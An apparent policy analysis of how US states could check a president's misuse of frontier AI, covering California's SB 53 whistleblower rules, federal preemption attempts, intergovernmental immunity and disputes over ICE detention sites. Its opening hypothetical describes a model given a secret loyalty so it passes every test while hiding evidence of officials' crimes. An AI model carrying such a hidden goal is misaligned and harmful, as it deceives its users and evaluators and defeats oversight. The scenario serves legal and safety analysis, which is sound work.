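Suppose a company in San Francisco supplies a model to federal investigators. An executive tells an engineer to give the model a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test and does its job well but hides evidence of crimes by a small group of senior officials. Forethought considers secret loyalties one of the main ways AI could help someone seize power, because the model could serve those officials for years without other users noticing.

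California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous behavior would qualify, but someone who trains them to be more useful might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Employees who aren't covered can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or refuses to take part in it.

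She also needs a violation or a danger to report. SB 53 doesn't prohibit secret loyalties, and she would struggle to show a danger from a catastrophic risk because hiding evidence doesn't injure 50 people. She would do better to compare the order with the company's published framework. If the framework promises to test every frontier model for hidden goals, and the executive has told the team to skip that test, the company is violating its framework and therefore the law. If the framework doesn't cover hidden goals, she may have to find another law that the plan violates, such as the federal ban on obstructing justice.

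If an employee with a good case reports her company to the attorney general, the state can investigate and sue the company for up to $1 million per violation. It can also pass her report to the governor and the legislature, which could hold a hearing. If the company fires her, she can ask a court for a temporary order to get her job back. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

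None of this switches the model off, but a secret loyalty stops being useful once investigators know about it, because they can then test the model, ignore its advice or buy another one. In this case, the information may do more good than cutting power to one data center.

The engineer's position is much worse if the work is classified. Disclosing classified information to a state attorney general could be a federal crime, and no state law can protect her from a federal prosecutor. She could lawfully report mostly to federal bodies, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and the president's party may control Congress.

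An attorney general might also want to warn the state that hosts a developer's data center. SB 53 lets California officials send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. New York's act is broader and lets the state share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, so from January 2027 New York could tell Indiana or Tennessee what it has learned. The host state could then use its power over the site to act on that information, if its officials were willing.

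### New bills in California

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that would go much further than SB 53. One package would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring, would let the Office of Emergency Services limit how much compute large developers use to build more capable models. The office could also delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these restrictions "speed limits".

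Becker's bill would give California its first direct power to stop some uses of frontier compute. Because the bill regulates developers, it might apply to their chips in other states, though companies would probably challenge that in court. Developers would also have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among research, safety work and customers. A sudden shift toward one large customer might show up in those figures, though the reports wouldn't necessarily identify the customer.

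However, the limits are meant to slow the development of more capable AI, and a president could abuse existing models without exceeding any of them. The office would also have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before acting, which would be hard to do in time to stop an urgent operation. The legislature has not yet considered either proposal.

### The conditions on OpenAI

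State attorneys general have already obtained stronger promises from one company, OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Attorneys general supervise charities and their assets, so those in both states could have gone to court to block OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission). In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

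Under those conditions, the nonprofit keeps control of the business and appoints its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's usual standards. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

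The safety committee thus has a power that SB 53 does not give any state official. But its members are OpenAI directors, and the attorneys general cannot order them to use this power. The states can go to court if OpenAI takes the power away or ignores the committee. The committee is also better placed to stop a release than to end a use already under way, and the conditions do not require its approval for each government contract.

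Neither Delaware nor California hosts any of the three largest data centers. Their influence over OpenAI came from its past as a charity, and they used it to reach an agreement when the company needed their cooperation. They could not easily repeat this with Google, SpaceXAI or Anthropic, which have no charity to convert.

### Compute that a state owns

A state that owned AI chips could refuse to run any job on them without a permit rule or a disclosure law. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would be "fully owned and hosted" and, if possible, part of the University of California. A group of 14 academics, labor representatives and other experts would work out its cost, management and access rules, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

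SB 53 provides no money for the group or the cluster. The section that creates the group takes effect only if the legislature funds it in a budget or another law. That funding would pay only for a plan, and the state would need a much larger sum to build the cluster.

New York is further along. Its Empire AI consortium of universities runs a research cluster in Buffalo and began with more than $400 million in public and private commitments. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, $400 million would buy about 1% of that site's capacity, so a president who wanted frontier compute could easily do without Empire AI's cluster.

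A small public cluster could still help with the problem the engineer faced, because searching a model for a secret loyalty takes far less compute than training it, though it does take expertise and many trial runs. State researchers could do the search on machines that neither the developer nor the president controls, if the developer gave them a copy of the model, either voluntarily or under a court order.

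## How Washington can override state AI law

Congress could override every state law on frontier AI with one sentence in a statute. Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to override these laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and several drafts of new legislation, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed an override. If an override always took this long, a state's refusal could outlast many abuses. But much of the delay occurred because Congress disagreed with the president.

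### Three kinds of preemption

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into express, field and conflict preemption. For all three, courts try to work out what Congress intended.

With express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute overrides. For example, a House draft from June 2026 would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Judges would then have to decide what those words cover.

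Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so strong, that courts see no room for state rules. Nuclear safety is one such field, so California had to rely on economic reasons when it blocked new nuclear plants. AI might become another if Congress created an agency that had to license every frontier training run. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that a much milder Senate bill could also trigger field preemption by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, help other agencies develop best practices. That seems doubtful, because the practices would be voluntary and courts look for pervasive regulation.

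Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement based on conflict preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the statement treats a law like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the FTC's theory, a developer might have to make its model's truthful answers less accurate to comply with Colorado's law, and would then be deceiving its customers in violation of federal law.

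Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace laws that states pass under their police power. But the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently, and has set it aside in areas where the federal government has long been active, such as shipping. The presumption would probably apply to a state fire code for data centers but not to a state rule on military AI.

### Why an executive order displaces nothing by itself

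The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order instructs the president's own officials. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that such an order cannot preempt state law unless it rests on a statute, and that companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down.

The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, many of them on death row, to comply with a ruling by the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, the Supreme Court sided with Texas, and the state executed José Medellín that August.

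Foreign affairs are a narrow exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments without Senate ratification. A president might therefore try to use an international agreement on AI against a state disclosure law, although in *Medellín* the Court treated this power as largely confined to settling legal claims.

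A president can also rely on existing statutes. The Energy Department's emergency power over electricity, for example, comes from a law Congress passed in 1935. So a state law withstands a president acting alone only when no statute gives the president the power to override it.

Ropes & Gray describes four ways for a preemption dispute to reach a court. A company can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to punish it, or sue state officials beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. Another state can sue if it can show that the law causes it injury, and the federal government can sue directly. Until a judge rules, a company that doesn't want to help the president can cite the state law as its reason for refusing. A company that wants to help can break the law and leave the state attorney general to sue.

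### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, then rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, which need only a simple majority. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it wanted to freeze. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

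The House version also had a constitutional weakness. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate without also regulating private actors. In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting. But Congress may not need to do much to satisfy this rule. In *Murphy*, the Court also approved of the law that stops states from regulating airfares, because it gives airlines a right to compete free of state rules. Congress could try giving AI developers a similar right.

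Republican leaders tried again that November. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) reports that they were considering adding the provision to the annual defense bill, and that President Trump promoted the idea on social media the next day. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) describes a last-minute attempt with no public text. Congress left the provision out of the final bill, but it passes a defense bill every year, and a short clause in one could remove a state's powers with little warning.

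### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
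- Other agencies must consider whether to give discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce them during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC must explain when its ban on deception displaces state law.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

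Section 8 tells those advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". It therefore leaves alone the powers over land and electricity that come closest to giving a host state a check on frontier compute. But the exemption covers only the proposal to Congress. The task force could still sue over a state's data-center law, agencies could still try to attach conditions to grants, and Congress could still preempt such laws. The exemption also doesn't cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the advisers could propose faster permits for every industry, which could weaken a state's power to hold up a data center.

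The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up the task force on January 9, with the attorney general or a designee as its chair. Jung found that every other agency had missed its March deadline, and that by late June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its funding notice. The FCC's deadline depends on that list, so the FCC did not yet have to act.

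The agencies' legal theories also have problems. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that states have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's, and that the FCC's power to preempt state law concerns telecommunications services, which may not include AI. The order also relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state burdens on interstate trade, but the Supreme Court recently held that a state law is not invalid just because it has effects in other states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

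In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework allowed for traditional state powers, such as preventing fraud and protecting children, and did not repeat the order's funding threats. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) predicted that state and federal rules would continue to overlap in the near term.

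The administration has a serious argument for a single rulebook. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if one large state requires a change in how the model works, everyone gets the change, including people who can't vote in that state. Large companies can afford lawyers to keep track of fifty legislatures, but start-ups often can't. The White House adds that the United States is racing foreign rivals and can't risk the delay. By Ropes & Gray's count, 38 states adopted or enacted AI laws in 2025, though many of these laws concern matters such as health care and consumer disclosure and have little to do with frontier models.

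### The lawsuit against Colorado

The task force's best-known target was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions did not discriminate. Musk's xAI sued on April 9, arguing that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection.

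The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, report that the department made only the equal protection argument. It argued that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate by race and sex by holding them responsible for unintended differences between groups, and was allowing them to discriminate deliberately by exempting systems meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said in the department's announcement (Justice Department, 2026) that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security".

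Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based mainly on notifying consumers. Jung counts the case as a win for the task force. But Broadband Breakfast notes that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

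The case is also weak evidence of whether Washington could defeat a state determined to defend its law, because Polis and the attorney general had both criticized Colorado's law before the lawsuit and the legislature had already delayed it. The Justice Department's argument wouldn't work against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic risks and have nothing to do with race or sex. xAI also challenged California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. California defended the requirement, and xAI appealed after a federal judge refused to block it.

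### Can threats work without a law?

*How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) argues that this focus on statutes and court rulings misses how the administration uses threats of lawsuits and lost funding to deter legislators from passing AI laws in the first place. The paper calls the result "managed federalism", in which states keep their formal authority but use it less.

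Ko and Stroud's main example is Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. A committee approved it unanimously, but it failed after federal officials and the industry opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media stalled after the December order. Ko and Stroud, who took part in early discussions of the proposal, claim only that the order may have been part of the reason.

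The Utah case is good evidence that federal opposition can help to kill a state bill, but the White House's influence there can't be separated from the industry's. Many state bills also fail for ordinary reasons in short legislative sessions. The threats didn't stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois enacted its own law in 2026 with audits that neither California nor New York requires. Ko and Stroud anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the number of state AI laws is a poor measure and that it matters more whether states are abandoning rules for developers and frontier systems, but the New York and Illinois laws are rules of that kind.

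The threats seem to work mainly on legislators who belong to the president's party, as most do in Utah and Arizona, or on officials who already had doubts, as in Colorado. There, they can work faster than a statute and are harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) that Washington can't coerce states by threatening funding they already depend on, but that case involved conditions in a statute. A state would find it harder to sue over a list that the Commerce Department had not yet published. A legislature that drops a disclosure bill because the White House objects seems unlikely to shut down a data center that the White House is using.

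### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Independent auditors would check their work. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

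Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, barring states from setting stricter rules. He also argued that state legislators had protected families from new technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Some companies also had reservations. According to Jung, Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states.

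Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written. The argument for the draft is that the federal government could regulate frontier AI better than states can. xAI meets California's disclosure requirement with a cursory framework, whereas the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such frameworks. In Illinois, developers hire and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be lenient, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Under the draft, CAISI could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses.

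Bullock also warns that if Congress does nothing, the executive branch will improvise. On June 12, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from all public use. A proper statute would give companies a fair process and limit what officials could do on their own.

Bullock objects to the breadth of the preemption clause. In the draft, "development" covers training, fine-tuning and the decision whether a model is safe enough to release. Courts usually look at what a state law does, not just at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a subject reserved to federal law. By the same reasoning, a state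 rule about selling a chatbot might be invalid if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many laws on children's use of chatbots.

The greater loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will probably be more dangerous and voters more concerned about it. Bullock fears that Congress would leave the 2026 rules in place for much longer than three years, because AI laws are so much harder to pass in Congress than in the states. Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which Congress replaced only the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal ones.

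Even that trade has a drawback if the aim is to check the president, because the officials at CAISI and the Commerce Department work for the president, unlike California's attorney general. State attorneys general could still sue, but they would be enforcing standards that federal officials could weaken.

The draft would probably displace California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, because that act would regulate AI development by limiting the compute companies use to build more capable models. A law that cut off electricity to data centers used for warrantless mass surveillance would be more likely to survive, because the draft leaves states free to regulate how people use AI after its release. A court could still find that such a law conflicted with another federal statute.

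### A narrower bill and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI companies, protect minors, decide what AI their agencies buy, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. California's proposed limits on compute don't obviously fall into any of the barred areas, so the bill might leave them in place, but it might block the monthly reports in the same proposal.

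Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the federal government block the release of some models, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The bill could make frontier AI safer, but it would also give the national executive a new power over developers and remove some of the states' powers.

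Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, led the talks. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would now have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

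### How fast an override could be

Washington's options differ greatly in speed, and most of them need someone outside the executive to agree.

| Route | Who must agree | Likely speed | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Both chambers, usually including 60 senators, and the president | Weeks in a crisis; otherwise months or years | Two failed attempts in 2025; several drafts in 2026 |
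| Lawsuit | A federal judge | Weeks for a temporary order; often years for a final ruling | Colorado replaced its law; a judge refused to block California's |
| Agency rule | An agency with authority from Congress | Usually a year or more | The FTC proposed a policy statement |
| Funding condition | An agency with authority from Congress, and the state itself | Months | No Commerce Department list by late June 2026 |
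| Emergency order under an existing statute | The president or a cabinet secretary | Hours or days | Used to keep power plants open |

Whether Washington can quickly override a state therefore depends on whether the president has a statute to rely on or a majority in Congress willing to pass one. A president with neither can only sue or put pressure on state officials. A determined state can resist both for months, long enough to obstruct an operation before an election. A president with a willing majority can remove the state's power altogether, although the other party can usually block the bill in the Senate if it holds at least 41 seats. The majority could prevent this by abolishing the 60-vote rule, which takes only a simple majority vote.

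State law is thus a better check on a president who defies Congress than on one who controls it. It still helps in the second case, because a president who had to ask Congress for a new power would probably have to explain publicly what it was for. But if a whole party supports an abuse, its members in Congress can change the law before most states can resist.

### A floor and a Democratic Congress

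The November 2026 elections changed which bills have a chance of passing. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (December 7, 2026). Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". As Broadband Breakfast describes it, states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, while federal law would replace weaker ones and apply where a state has none. This reverses Trahan's position from June, when she accepted a three-year freeze in exchange for federal safety rules.

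A federal floor works well when the rules are easy to compare. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter and would survive. An Illinois audit by an auditor the company chose would be harder to compare with a federal audit by a licensed one, and a company that disliked the Illinois rule could ask a court to decide which protects people more. Even a clear floor wouldn't protect every stricter law, because the Supreme Court has held that a federal statute can override a state law that conflicts with its purpose, even if the statute's preemption clause doesn't cover that law.

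A Democratic majority in either chamber can block a federal ceiling on state AI rules. To enact a federal floor, Democrats would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). If neither side can pass its bill, the state laws stay in force, at least until a new Congress takes office in January 2029.

A national emergency could end the deadlock sooner. In October 2001, a Senate controlled by Democrats passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and President Bush signed it 45 days after the September 11 attacks. After a major attack involving AI, a president who blamed state restrictions for weakening the country's defenses might get Congress to override those restrictions just as quickly.

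## Compute used or seized by the federal government

A state trying to check a president would eventually have to act against a data center that the federal government was already using. The state could lose in court even if Congress had never preempted its law, because the Constitution limits what states can do to federal operations. That limit is fairly loose when the federal government is one of the data center's many customers, and very strict when it owns the building.

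### The two prongs of intergovernmental immunity

The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a bank that Congress had chartered. *State and Local Property Law Responses to Federal Actions* (Godar, 2026) divides the modern doctrine into two rules: states may not regulate the United States directly, and they may not discriminate against it or those it deals with.

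Under the first prong, a state can't make the Army get a zoning permit for a barracks, but it can often regulate the company that builds the barracks. In 1940, the Supreme Court let New York require a contractor on a federal post office to lay safety planks over the steel beams. The rule applied to the contractor and added little to the cost. The Court warned that such a rule would have to give way if it handicapped the government's plans.

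The second prong requires equal treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a state law that made it easier for some federal contract workers to win workers' compensation, because state and private employers didn't bear the same costs. A state could therefore cap noise from all data centers, but couldn't set a lower cap for those with Pentagon contracts.

State permit requirements are harder to defend than safety rules because a state can refuse a permit. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky tried to require state air permits for Army bases, TVA power plants and a uranium enrichment plant. Although the Clean Air Act already made federal facilities meet state pollution limits, the Supreme Court held that they could operate without Kentucky's permits, because a state permit requirement binds federal facilities only if Congress has clearly said so.

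Congress amended the act the next year to require the permits. Federal facilities now have to follow many state rules on air and water pollution, waste and drinking water, but the president can exempt them when doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. An exemption from air pollution rules lasts up to a year, and the president can renew it. Congress has gone less far on zoning. Godar notes that agencies planning a building only have to consider local zoning laws.

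### What happened with detention centers

Immigration detention is the nearest real test of these rules. Since 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has rented, contracted for and bought buildings around the country for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). WTOP's *Judge extends pause on work to turn Maryland warehouse into immigrant detention* (2026) reports that the purchases include 11 warehouses. Many states and towns have tried to keep these facilities out.

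California and New Jersey had already tried to ban privately run immigration detention, through laws that applied to companies and not to the federal government. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down California's ban in 2022, and the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's in July 2025. Both courts looked at the bans' effect, which was to make the government buy and run its own facilities if it wanted to hold immigrants in those states. The Third Circuit wrote that states can't regulate companies "in a way that severely undercuts a federal function" (quoted in Newsday's *NJ law banning immigration detention contracts overturned by US appeals court*).

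Chief Judge Mary Murguia dissented in the Ninth Circuit and Judge Thomas Ambro in the Third. They argued that a law binding only private companies doesn't regulate the United States directly, even if it causes the government a lot of trouble. Congress can preempt such a law if it dislikes it. This view would help a host state a great deal, because a president wanting to override a state rule on contractors would have to persuade Congress first. Both courts have so far rejected it.

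New Jersey's ban didn't even cause a delay. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Murphy*, the prison company CoreCivic sued in February 2023 and won a permanent injunction on August 29. Its contract for the state's one private detention center was due to expire two days later.

Narrower measures against single buildings did better:

| Site | Who owns it | What the state or locality did | How long it stopped work |
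|---|---|---|---|
| Leavenworth, Kansas | CoreCivic, which also runs it | Enforced an existing permit rule | Nearly a year |
| Elkridge, Maryland | A developer, with DHS as tenant | Revoked permits it had already granted | 189 days |
| Williamsport, Maryland | DHS | Sued under federal environmental law | From March 11, 2026, by court order |

In Leavenworth, CoreCivic tried to reopen a closed prison for ICE without the special-use permit that the city required, and the Justice Department sided with the company. In February 2026, the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld an injunction against CoreCivic, Salina Post (2026) reported. The city was applying its ordinary procedure, and the judges saw no evidence that it had singled out the company for its federal work.

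The city then agreed to let the prison reopen, with conditions. *Leavenworth relents, will allow prison to reopen and house ICE detainees* (Hollingsworth and Hanna, 2026) describes a three-year permit that sets minimum staffing, bans the detention of minors and creates a city oversight committee. One commissioner voted for it partly to avoid an expensive lawsuit. Of all these disputes, this one came closest to giving a local government control, because the permit expires, limits how the company uses the building and provides for oversight. But if CoreCivic breaks the conditions, the city will have to close a running prison full of federal detainees, which no court has yet let it do.

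Howard County, Maryland, approved the conversion of an Elkridge office building in 2025 but revoked the permits on February 2, 2026. Within weeks it passed an emergency law that let only government agencies hold permits for buildings with holding cells. On August 10, a federal judge ordered the county to let the work continue. *Federal judge says proposed immigration facility in Howard County can move forward* (Brown, 2026) reports that the developer had spent over $21 million, was accruing about $5,000 a day in interest, and said it might go bankrupt. The county gave notice of an appeal two weeks later, according to *Howard County plans to appeal federal ruling on Elkridge ICE facility* (Reed, 2026). *Construction resumes on proposed ICE facility in Elkridge* (Reed, 2026) reports that crews were back at work by August 27.

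DHS paid $102.4 million for a warehouse in Williamsport, Maryland, that it planned to convert into an ICE detention center. Maryland argued that DHS had broken the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects before going ahead, but didn't claim any power to refuse the project. *State of Maryland v. Markwayne Mullin et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) found that DHS had wrongly treated the conversion of the building, which had four toilets and two water fountains, as too minor to need a full study. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court halts planned ICE detention center in Maryland* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer also conceded at the hearing that the agency "does have to comply with state and local law", which is more than *Hancock* requires.

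Maryland got its first order one day after asking for it, and a longer injunction five weeks later. No other tool in these cases worked as quickly against a federally owned site. But NEPA only requires a process, so DHS could do the study and then open the facility whatever the study found. The order also works only if federal officials obey it. In September, New Jersey and a local township told another court they were investigating reports that ICE was using a warehouse there in violation of an order, according to Law360's *NJ Flags Possible Unauthorized ICE Activity At Warehouse*.

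Some cities restricted the water supply instead. Social Circle, Georgia, has about 5,500 residents, and DHS planned to hold at least 7,500 people in a warehouse there. City officials locked the water meter and said they would keep it locked until DHS explained how it would handle water and sewage. Salt Lake City capped the water a planned facility could use, citing a drought. Godar thinks such measures may survive a legal challenge if the city owns the utility and applies the same capacity limits to everyone. Legal Planet's *The Most NIMBY Man In The World* points out that a new connection can take months even without a formal refusal.

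### Where the comparison with data centers fails

The delays at Leavenworth, Elkridge and Williamsport all affected buildings that had not yet opened, while facilities already operating mostly stayed open. Newark asked a court to close a detention center that had opened without city inspections or a certificate of occupancy, but did not get the order, according to The Fulcrum's *States, cities, and advocates fight immigration detention growth in court*. Portland, Oregon, found that a permit condition limiting how long ICE can hold people in one building was violated 25 times in ten months, and has started a process that could end in fines or revocation of the permit.

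An environmental challenge like Maryland's would be even harder to bring against a working data center. Maryland estimated that turning the Williamsport warehouse into a 1,500-bed detention center would raise its sewage from 25,000 gallons a day to 188,000. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to reading citizens' mail without any such change, so a state would struggle to find similar environmental harm.

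Small computing jobs are also easier to move than detainees. But a gigawatt cluster would be harder to replace than a detention center, since DHS can hold detainees, though badly, in almost any large warehouse.

In one respect, a host state might have a better case than California did. Congress has told the DHS secretary to "arrange for appropriate places of detention", and the Ninth Circuit relied on that statute when it struck down California's ban. A president who used AI to spy on political opponents would have no such statute to cite. Intergovernmental immunity protects lawful federal functions, so the state could argue that the immunity doesn't cover such spying. But a judge would have to agree that the spying was illegal, probably while it was still going on.

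### Private clusters under federal contract

The executive branch now gets frontier AI mostly by buying it from companies, the arrangement that leaves states the most room to regulate. Ordinary rules on emissions, fire safety and wages still apply to a data center with federal customers. In 2025, for example, the Ninth Circuit let Washington state apply its minimum wage and health and safety rules to an ICE facility in Tacoma run by the GEO Group, a prison company. In July 2026, GEO asked the Supreme Court to review the health and safety ruling in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Bob Ferguson* (2026). A decision could narrow what states can require of any federal contractor.

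Contractors sometimes claim to share the government's immunity from lawsuits. When a judge rejected that defense in a separate case over detainees' work, the Supreme Court refused to let the private prison firm GEO appeal immediately, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court rules against private prison firm facing forced-work suit* (2026). A data center operator whose immunity defense was rejected would usually have to go through a trial before appealing.

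A state that wanted to limit how federal customers use compute would do best with a rule that applies to all customers, such as a ban on warrantless bulk searches of private communications. The Third Circuit's New Jersey ruling might not apply to such a rule, because the court limited it to "a market where the federal government is the only available counterparty", and compute has many private buyers. Godar also expects fewer problems for state rules that repeat existing federal requirements, such as the Fourth Amendment's rules on warrants.

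But a state law that copied the Fourth Amendment could forbid only what the Constitution already forbids, and the president's lawyers would say that the program was constitutional. The state would still gain its own right to investigate and sue the company without waiting for a federal prosecutor, who works for the president, to act.

### Data centers on federal land

President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting directed the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make federal land available for large projects. The Energy Department named four sites the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. Under the usual plan, a company would lease the land, then build and own the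 data center.

How much state law applies on federal land depends on the land's legal history. On most federal land, such as national forests, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. The Supreme Court held in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) that a state could require a company mining in a national forest to get an environmental permit, though it assumed that the state couldn't use the permit to decide how the land is used. A private data center on such land might therefore need state air and water permits but not zoning approval.

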